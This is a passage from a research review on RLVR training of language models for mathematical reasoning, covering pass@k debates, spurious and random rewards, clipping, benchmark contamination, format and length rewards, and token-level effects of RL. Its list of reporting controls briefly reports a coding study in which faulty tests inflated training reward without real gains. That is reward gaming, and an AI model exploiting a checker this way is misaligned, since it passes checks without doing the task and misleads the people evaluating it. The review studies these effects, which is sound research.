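Yue and colleagues also tested rival explanations. A trained model might fall behind only because its answers vary less, so they raised its sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable, until its output was as random as the base model's. This helped slightly but did not close the gap. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 raised pass@k a little, but the base model still scored higher at large k. A small KL penalty, which one might expect to preserve the base model's range, left accuracy with one attempt about the same but made pass@128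 much lower.

In one reinforcement learning run, the model's single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts kept falling. If training had been teaching the model to solve new problems, both numbers should have risen.

They also checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. The trained model wrote 16 answers to each of two AIME problems. Per token, these answers were about as probable under the base model as the more probable of the base model's own answers. Reweighting predicts this result, though two problems are a very small sample. (A later section covers attempts to reproduce the gains by intervening in the base model.)

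Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by imitating R1's written reasoning, performed much better than its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. This is probably because distillation supplies solutions from a stronger model, whereas RLVR can reinforce only solutions that the model being trained generates itself.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of current RLVR models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They suggest that larger training runs, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might give different results.

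### Lucky answers and short training runs

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time, and a language model can guess better than chance. A base model's pass@1024 on AIME could therefore come largely from lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They took the hardest problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%, and read the reasoning behind the correct answers. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had at least one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. The trained model did no better, with 23 of 25 on GSM8K and 4 of 6 on AIME 2024.

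Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, automated the check so they could apply it to every correct answer. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. They used an 8B model from DeepSeek to judge each solution several times, and compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR.

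With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was clearest on AIME 2025, whose problems were published too late to be in the base model's training data. On two easier tests the models differed little, because the base model solved most problems within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

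The result therefore depends on two competitions with 30 problems each, and on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and acknowledge that it makes mistakes. A judge that is a reasoning model may also be more likely to approve a thorough explanation than a terse one. Wen and colleagues' definition requires reasoning to be complete, so a correct solution that skips steps could fail.

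They also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning before it. Suppose a share $s$ of the policy's attempts at a problem contain sound reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $a$, and flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability $b$. In a large group of rollouts, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\bar A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-s)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{flawed}} = \frac{-s\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

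where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $s = 0.2$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, these come to about +1.46 and −0.36. Sound reasoning becomes more common although the reward never examined it.

The argument assumes that the model already produces some sound reasoning, because at $s = 0$ there is none to reinforce. It is therefore compatible with the view that reinforcement learning makes existing reasoning more likely. Flawed solutions that reach the right answer also earn the full reward. After 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came from flawed reasoning.

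A separate objection concerns the length and variety of training. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) team suspected in 2025 that earlier experiments had covered a single domain, such as mathematics, and stopped before the policy had begun to explore. The ProRL team found new reasoning patterns after its own training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Longer training alone may not be enough, since pass@256 fell throughout the run that Yue and colleagues tracked.

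### The case for creation

A model may know every step of a solution and still be unable to combine the steps. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RL can teach this ability. According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), Yuan and colleagues first trained models on individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, and withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. RL could then teach the models to combine the functions, which they had been unable to do before, and this ability carried over to new settings.

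Wang and colleagues use probability to explain why small improvements can have this effect. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it gets all five right with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$, or about once in 400 attempts. Raising the success rate of each step to 70% gives $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, or about once in six attempts.

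The arithmetic also shows why training on single steps helps. Wang and colleagues used groups of eight rollouts. Only about 2% of groups attempting the full chain would contain a success, and with GRPO the model would learn nothing from the rest. If the groups attempted a single step instead, 94% would contain both successes and failures.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea with invented algebraic systems, to rule out answers remembered from pretraining. In one, loosely based on the Enigma cipher machine, letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25, and combining two settings means adding them letter by letter, starting again from A after Z. So ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. The others used encrypted directions, knitting instructions and moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 single operations and tested them on chains of two to five operations.

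Before training, the models failed all 128 attempts at some of the test problems. After training, they could solve 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%. No chain of steps had appeared in training. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps also predicted its accuracy on the whole chain well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

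The Llama and Gemma models became noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered, while Qwen declined much less. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the objective, which maximises average reward without protecting any particular skill.

A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3% per attempt, using the usual 95% bound. At the success rate in the five-step example, a model would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Some of the "unsolvable" problems may therefore have been solvable within 1,024 attempts, which Yue and colleagues regard as a realistic number. Still, a rise in the success rate from almost zero to 60% is large.

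No chain ever received a reward, so the improvement must have come through the shared weights, which the ideal formula for penalised RL does not include.

### A study with known pretraining data

Nobody outside the companies that develop models such as Qwen2.5 knows exactly what the models were trained on. When a base model solves a problem on its 500th attempt, it may have worked out the solution or recalled a similar one from its training text. Wen and colleagues could not say which explained the base model's good results on the easier tests. Pan and colleagues add that a benchmark gain may come from peculiarities of the training pipeline rather than better reasoning.

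Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided the problem by creating all the data themselves. A program generated networks of quantities that depend on one another, then turned each network into a word problem with a setting such as a zoo or a school. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, and used separate data for each later stage. Because they knew the correct network for every problem, a program could check each step of a solution. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which excluded lucky answers without relying on a judge.

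They then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. The results depended on both the test problems and the training problems.

| Test problems | Base model | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all within 128 attempts | Pass@1 rises; pass@128 does not, whatever the RL data |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some within 128 attempts | Pass@128 rises after RL on 11–14 operations |
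| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | Pass@128 rises after RL on 11–14 operations |

The last row is the best evidence that RL can teach new reasoning. Neither pretraining nor RL included problems that long, and the base model could solve hardly any of them, but they became solvable after RL on somewhat easier problems. Zhang and colleagues say that RL should use problems at the model's "edge of competence", where the model fails on most attempts but not all. It has little left to learn from easier problems and almost never earns a reward on much harder ones.

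RL therefore began by reinforcing correct solutions that the base model already sometimes produced on problems with 11–14 operations. The resulting skill extended to problems where the base model had produced almost no correct solutions. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with single steps and longer chains.

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because the base model solved nearly all problems with 2–10 operations within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to rise. The experiment can explain why RL sometimes brings no gain at large $k$, but not why Yue and colleagues' trained models did worse than their base models.

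In a second experiment, the researchers kept the RL stage fixed and varied the pretraining data. During pretraining, the models saw one kind of setting in problems of 2 to 20 operations and another only in problems of two operations. RL then used both settings equally, at all lengths. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the models' skills to it. With 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The models' correct solutions to short problems in the second setting mostly copied structures from the first, but their correct solutions to longer problems more often used new ones.

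Midtraining also affected how well the models reasoned. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed computing budget between midtraining and RL, both on problems with 11–14 operations. Using most of the budget for midtraining and a little for RL worked best on problems of that length. On problems with 15–20 operations, using most of it for RL after some midtraining worked best, and combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8%. Differences in midtraining may help explain why Qwen models respond to RL much better than Llama models. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which Llama models midtrained on structured reasoning data caught up with stronger Qwen base models after RL.

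Because only the pretraining data differed between runs in the second experiment, it supports causal claims that studies of public models can't. But the exact thresholds are unlikely to carry over to commercial models. The models in the experiment had 100 million parameters, 70 times fewer than the smallest Qwen2.5 model that Yue and colleagues tested, and had read only arithmetic word problems. The difficulty of those problems can be measured by the number of operations, but nobody can say how many operations an olympiad problem lies beyond a model's pretraining data, or what would count as 1% exposure to a branch of mathematics. The more general finding, that RL needs occasional successes to learn from and can extend them to somewhat harder problems, is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it follows from how the update works and other experiments agree with it.

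### What can a model reach?

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on which behaviours a model can practically produce with a finite number of samples, a finite amount of training and a limited divergence from its starting point. They call this set of behaviours the model's *accessible support*. Elicitation is training that makes behaviours within the set more likely, and creation is training that enlarges the set. They use this definition because a base model gives almost every response some probability, which makes it nearly pointless to ask whether a solution was already "in" the model.

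They distinguish four situations:

- The model already behaves in the desired way often, and training makes it more reliable.
- The behaviour is rare but turns up if one samples enough. Reinforcing it can produce a large jump in test scores, which is easy to mistake for creation.
- Success requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling hardly ever gets there. Search, rewards for partial progress or the use of tools may help.
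- The behaviour is out of reach altogether, and the model needs new information.

On this view, the name of the training method doesn't determine whether it creates a capability or elicits one. SFT can create a capability if the examples come from a stronger model or from a search, and RL may only elicit one. Li and Liu accept that RL can help create capabilities, but they credit the search, tools or interaction used with it. This seems too narrow, because in Wang and colleagues' experiment ordinary GRPO on single operations was enough to make longer chains reachable.

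Li and Liu argue their case without experiments and say that there is no single way to measure accessible support. Qu tries to measure something similar before training and use it to predict what RL will achieve. Qu measures how often the model produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts, and how well it carries out each required step when told which step to take.

Qu's test used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 58213 into 82135, and G then turns that into 12135. Qu fine-tuned three small models on different examples, applied the same RL to each, and tested them on problems that combined two to four operations. The table shows the percentage of 150 new problems that each model solved within 64 attempts, before and after RL. The figures after RL are averages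 over three runs.

| Fine-tuning before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3 → 38 | 2 → 24 | 9 → 55 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18 → 48 | 63 → 99 | 7 → 32 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 97 |

With one exception, RL helped only the models that could already solve some of the new problems. The exception was Gemma after fine-tuning on F and G separately. According to its training logs, it solved 6 of 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were evidently enough for RL to help. Predicting whether RL will help therefore requires measuring success on the prompts that RL will use.

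None of the three models solved any of the new problems, although each carried out F and G almost perfectly after fine-tuning on them separately. Multiplying their step accuracies would have predicted near-perfect results on combinations. Choosing and linking steps seems to be a separate skill, which Wang and colleagues' models may already have had. Fine-tuning on single operations might also have taught Qu's models to stop after one operation.

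The second measure, which tests the steps separately, was less useful. Models that had seen G only inside combinations failed almost every test of G on its own, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show this measure to be better than the first. The experiments also used small models and a toy task, and ordinary mathematics problems can often be broken into steps in several ways.

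### Disagreements about facts and about the word "new"

Some of the dispute is about facts. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake trained ones in coding as well as mathematics. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron (2025), which reports that its trained model still beat the base model at up to 1,024 attempts, with a particularly persistent gap on LiveCodeBench. Both results can be right, since the studies tested different models and different versions of the benchmark, but they can't both hold for RLVR in general. Researchers also disagree about how often a base model's correct answers to hard problems rest on sound reasoning. Human readers could settle this by checking a large sample of answers from base and trained models without knowing which model wrote them.

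The effect of RL may also depend on the model it starts from. Qu cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied RL directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining and found that both pass@1 and pass@k at larger $k$ could rise. When SFT came first, RL mostly made the model more consistent. But Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in mathematics and saw pass@k fall at large $k$, so the absence of SFT can't fully explain the rise in pass@k that Bansal and colleagues found.

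Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Zhang and colleagues list Wen and colleagues' paper among those that found gains beyond pretraining, while Wang and colleagues list it among those that found RLVR only amplifies abilities the base model already has. Wen and colleagues' paper supports both descriptions, because it reports that sound reasoning became more common after RLVR and that the base model could already sometimes reason soundly.

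The answer also depends on whether combining existing steps counts as new reasoning. Wang and colleagues say that RLVR may add no new knowledge but that reliably completing a long chain is a new capability. Someone who counts only new steps as new would call the same result elicitation. The number of attempts a researcher allows also affects the conclusion. If RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 400 to one in six, a researcher who allows 1,024 attempts will probably record a solution both before and after training, while one who allows 16 will probably record a new ability.

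## Can scores rise after reinforcement learning for reasons other than the reward?

Both sides of the dispute over new reasoning usually credit rising test scores to rewards for correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing what earned the reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba base model with extra pretraining on mathematics. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

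| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 after 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer that the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box, as Qwen's prompt asks | 13.8 |

With the same coin toss, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

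It might seem that random rewards help because most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct. But GRPO compares answers within a group, so if most rewarded answers are correct, most penalised ones are too, and on average the effects cancel. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a more general rule. If a checker accepts a random share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a random share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the useful part of the reward shrinks by the factor

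$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A model can learn from a very unreliable checker. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, so that $J = 0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with no rewards flipped. When they flipped half the rewards, $J$ was zero and the model learned nothing. A reward assigned by coin toss also has $J = 0$, so the 21.4-point gain can't come from information in the reward.

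### More answers with code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It could not run the code, so it made up the output too. Yet 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of its answers without code. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, nearly half of the total gain.

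Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly by making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. In another experiment, they rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, and the gain from the format reward disappeared. Rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score under the same restriction, so writing code can't be the only habit involved.

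Correct rewards also seem to have improved the model's answers without code. With these rewards, the share of answers with code rose at first and then fell as the answers without code got better.

### Does clipping favour existing habits?

These experiments identify a habit that raises the score, but they don't explain why random rewards would strengthen it. Shao and colleagues attribute this effect to clipping.

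GRPO often makes several updates on one batch of rollouts. For each token, it tracks the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the rollout. With the usual limit of 0.2, a rollout with a positive advantage stops pushing a token up once this ratio passes 1.2. A rollout with a negative advantage stops pushing it down once the ratio falls below 0.8. Random rewards make positive and negative advantages equally common, so the average effect on a token depends on its ratio:

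- Between 0.8 and 1.2, the upward and downward pushes cancel.
- Above 1.2, only the downward pushes remain.
- Below 0.8, only the upward pushes remain.

Clipping pulls a token's probability back when it has moved too far in either direction. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this favours likely tokens. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it has no overall tendency to rise or fall. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, clipping sometimes pulls this token up but never down. The same is true of any token that starts above about 0.83. Over many updates, this could make the model's usual outputs even more common.

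To test whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards, Shao and colleagues trained without it. They either switched it off or made only one update per batch, which keeps every ratio at 1, so nothing is clipped. None of these runs reproduced the steady improvement within 650 steps. However, they were unstable, and with some random seeds they reached high scores by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper. In the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and say that the random rewards behind such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

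In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same settings with a different prompt and found the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They calculated that the main part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction was too small for the model to learn from.

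That ratio is less decisive than it looks, because under random rewards the main part of the update keeps changing direction and largely cancels out, while a bias keeps pushing the same way. If the bias is one seventeenth the size of each independent random step, its total effect matches theirs after about $17^2 \approx 290$ steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. The bias may be much smaller, since 17 is the minimum ratio. The improvement without clipping is better evidence, because it shows that scores can rise without this bias.

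### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues gave models only the first part of each test problem. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, with "$2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power?", and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question. The table shows the results for models given the first 60% of each problem.

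| Test | Result | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Completed the problem word for word | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500 | Gave the correct answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | Completed the problem word for word | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | Gave the correct answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The contrast between the old and new tests is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many MATH-500 problems. Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised. This is compatible with the clipping explanation, because memorised text consists mostly of high-probability tokens. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 switch from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

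To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. The answers were often long decimals, so the correct reward gave partial credit for being close. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards did not reliably improve performance, and rewarding errors made it collapse.

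Wu and colleagues conclude that the leak, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the gains on MATH-500. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than novelty. For example, writing code might help a model with a geometry problem but do little to make its long division more precise. New competition problems are a closer comparison. On AIME 2025, published after Qwen2.5-Math, Shao and colleagues found that scores changed by between −0.4 and +4.5 points when the reward was based on something other than the correct answer. The largest gain is equivalent to between one and two of the test's 30 problems.

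Part of the apparent gain also comes from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Alibaba's official chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, made Qwen base models much worse at MATH-500. Much of the improvement during RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it could reach without the template. A post from Shao's team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt, without any training, raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, which is close to the gain from random rewards.

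### Model strength

Chen and colleagues also tested whether random rewards help by making the model more confident. They measured the policy's entropy, which is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few responses. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve either way. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, accuracy fluctuated without improving much. They conclude that lower entropy alone doesn't improve performance.

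Instead, they argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, correct rewards would give those answers a total advantage of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

Chen and colleagues define damage as the total advantage that correct answers lose when rewards are random rather than correct. In a group of 16 answers, the average damage is 4 if half are correct but only 1.75 if 14 are, so strong models lose less. However, the average damage equals the entire advantage that correct rewards would have given, so correct answers gain nothing on average. The calculation can explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, but not why accuracy rises.

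Their experiments also included models other than Qwen-Math. Trained on random rewards without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy fell sharply. It also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, made steady early gains when trained on AIME problems, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less on MATH-500.

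Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence that contamination doesn't explain the gains. The result for the smaller Qwen model suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce them. The Llama result is weaker evidence, because Chen and colleagues describe both its base model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500 too.

### What remains undecided

Gupta and Joshi regard the cause of the gains as an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The size of the effect is also in doubt. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. But Oertell and colleagues used a learning rate one fifth as high as in the original study, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, so their result doesn't refute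 the original one.

Newer evidence also complicates the idea that only Qwen models benefit. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. When the training kept an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, an OLMo 2 checkpoint's score on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on random tokens without the instruction gave a very different result. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The model can't have practised retrieving leaked answers to the training questions, because there were no questions. But the instruction also told it how to write the final answer, so the gain could come from better formatting, better reasoning or both.

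Direct evidence supports the leak, the prompt and the habit of writing code as explanations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains on MATH-500. It is still unclear how much each contributed and whether clipping was necessary. A better test would be to train the same model with and without clipping, using many random seeds, and compare its scores on leaked problems with its scores on newly written ones of the same kind and difficulty.

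### Rewards for format and length

A reward that doesn't check answers can also raise scores by tracking something that affects how the grader scores them. A base model might reach the right answer but carry on writing, or never put the answer where the grader reads it. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward only for correct mathematical formatting. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this gave about 85% of the early improvement within 15 steps, then scores stopped improving.

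They then added a reward for length, which was highest at half the maximum length and fell for shorter or longer answers. The table shows average scores on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another competition.

| Model | Before RL | Format only | Format and length | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
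| Llama 3.1 8B with extra midtraining | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 |

Xin and colleagues report that rewarding format and length achieves more than 90% of the performance of correct rewards in every model family. That percentage compares final scores, which include what the model could do before training. If only the gains from training are compared, the share is 85% for the Llama model and 78% for the largest Qwen model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, format and length rewards score higher than correct rewards, but this lead is fragile because more than half of it comes from two extra AIME problems.

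Clipping can't explain these gains, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.0 without clipping when rewarded for format and length. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base solved 1.0% of MATH-500 before training and 27.4% after training on format alone. A formatting reward probably didn't teach the model that much mathematics, so the starting score seems to have understated what it could already do. Xin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly activates knowledge from pretraining. Their results support this for these models and training runs, but rewarding format doesn't test what longer training on correct answers might add.

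### Longer answers and "aha moments"

Reasoning models often write longer answers as RL progresses, and it's tempting to conclude that they are learning to think for longer. The loss function can produce the same trend. In the version of GRPO that Wu and colleagues used, leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} w_{i,t}\,A_i$$

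Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $w_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for token $t$. Dividing by length spreads the advantage over the whole answer. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1. If one has 200 tokens and the other 2,000, each token gets a weight of −0.005 in the short answer and −0.0005 in the long one, so training discourages the long answer one-tenth as strongly per token. Among right answers, training encourages short ones more strongly per token than long ones.

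A model trained with a version of GRPO that divides by answer length can drift towards long answers on problems it gets wrong, even if the extra text never helps. Zichen Liu and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. The GRPO objective that Chen and colleagues give does not divide by length either, so knowing that a model was trained with GRPO is not enough to tell whether this bias affected it.

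Some of the growth in length may still be useful. In figures listed by Xin and colleagues, a 7B model distilled from R1 scores 60.1% on MATH-500 with a limit of about 3,000 tokens and 88.1% with a limit of about 8,000. Plotting the lengths of right and wrong answers separately would help show whether the bias is involved, since it should especially lengthen wrong ones. Repeating the run with Dr. GRPO would test whether the bias is the cause.

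Reasoning models sometimes stop, question their own working and try again. People often cite these "aha moments" as something RL taught the models. Zichen Liu and colleagues also found them in base models, so RL may only have made them more common. A passage that looks like careful thought also doesn't always improve the answer. Shao and colleagues found that a fine-tuned OLMo 2 model wrote code in 98% of its answers to MATH-500. It was right 21% of the time when it used code and 40% when it didn't. To show that RL taught a model useful self-correction, researchers would need to count these passages before and after RL and check whether they turn wrong answers into right ones.

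### Controls to report before crediting a reward

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies of RLVR. Together with the experiments above, it suggests the following controls:

- Train the same checkpoint with random rewards and with a reward for format alone. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points on MATH-500. The difference is a rough guide, since the two rewards may improve the model in different ways.
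- Report the starting model's score with several prompts, with and without the chat template, and compare the trained model with the best of these scores.
- Repeat the experiment on another model family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.
- Test on problems published after the model's training data ends, and check whether the model can complete the older test problems from their opening words.
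- Describe the grader and its settings, including how strictly it treats format. The survey cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different ways.
- State the token limit, whether the loss divides by length, and how often clipping occurs. If one of these might explain the result, repeat the run without it.
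- Use several random seeds and report the final checkpoint as well as the best one. Scores that wander at random will sometimes be high, and picking the best checkpoint turns that into an apparent gain.
- Report pass@k as well as pass@1.
- Measure accuracy with a more reliable check than the one that gives the reward. In one coding study in the survey, faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.20.

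## What changes in a model's word choices and internal activity?

A higher test score after RL doesn't show what the model does differently when it writes a solution. To find out, researchers can give the pre-RL model one piece of the RL-trained model's behaviour at a time and measure how much of the score improvement this reproduces. They can also compare the two models' internal activity.

### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

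In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Siyu Zhang, Yuquan Lu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. On the 120 problems of the AIME competitions from 2022 to 2025, the share of correct attempts rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The model's answers were about twice as long as before training and usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem". They contained "Wait" 5.7 times on average, up from 0.3.

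To see which of the trained model's choices mattered, the researchers built a hybrid that writes each answer as follows:

1. Both models read the problem and the answer so far.
2. A program compares the two models' most probable next tokens.
3. If the tokens are the same, the base model chooses the next token by ordinary random sampling.
4. If they differ, the program writes the trained model's most probable token.
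5. Both models read the longer text, and the process repeats.

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the hybrid was right in 18.4% of attempts. The share of the gain that it recovered is

$$\frac{18.44 - 10.00}{19.32 - 10.00} \approx 90.5\%$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them based on Llama 3.2 3B.

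RL affects more than 4% of an answer. Hybrid answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, of which the trained model chose about 250, and the base model had to continue from each of those. These choices nearly doubled the length of the answers. The trained model also had to process the whole text to identify where its choices differed from the base model's. It may therefore deserve the credit for a hybrid answer's success, even though the base model chose 96% of the tokens.

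A disagreement can also exaggerate what training changed. Suppose the base model gives "So" a probability of 51% and "But" 49%, and the trained model reverses these probabilities. The models hardly differ, yet the hybrid writes "But" every time. This may be why the hybrid scored slightly higher than the trained model on MATH-500 (85.3% against 84.4%), though the difference could also be due to chance.

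The researchers tried simpler changes on the same AIME problems.

| Change to the base model | Correct attempts | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Begin with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 17% |
| Begin with "Alright", then use the base model's own favourite token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's favourite token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 91% |

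Every hybrid answer also began with "Alright", so the last two rows differ only in whose favourite token goes into the text. The trained model's choices are worth 3.7 points more. (As with SFT and RL earlier, the effects may depend on each other, so these percentages don't divide the gain into separate causes.)

The 35% figure for a single word is somewhat uncertain, because the base model's score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs and extending the opening to "Alright, I" halved the improvement.

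Siyu Zhang's team counted 9,099 changes in 38 successful hybrid answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row. Three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening and pause words such as "Wait", which people associate with careful reasoning. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain places, such as before a new section that follows a formula, lowered its accuracy to 4.5%. In another test, the team forced the word whenever it was among the five most probable next tokens. All 282 answers with six or more forced insertions were wrong, although the trained model writes "Wait" nearly that often on its own.

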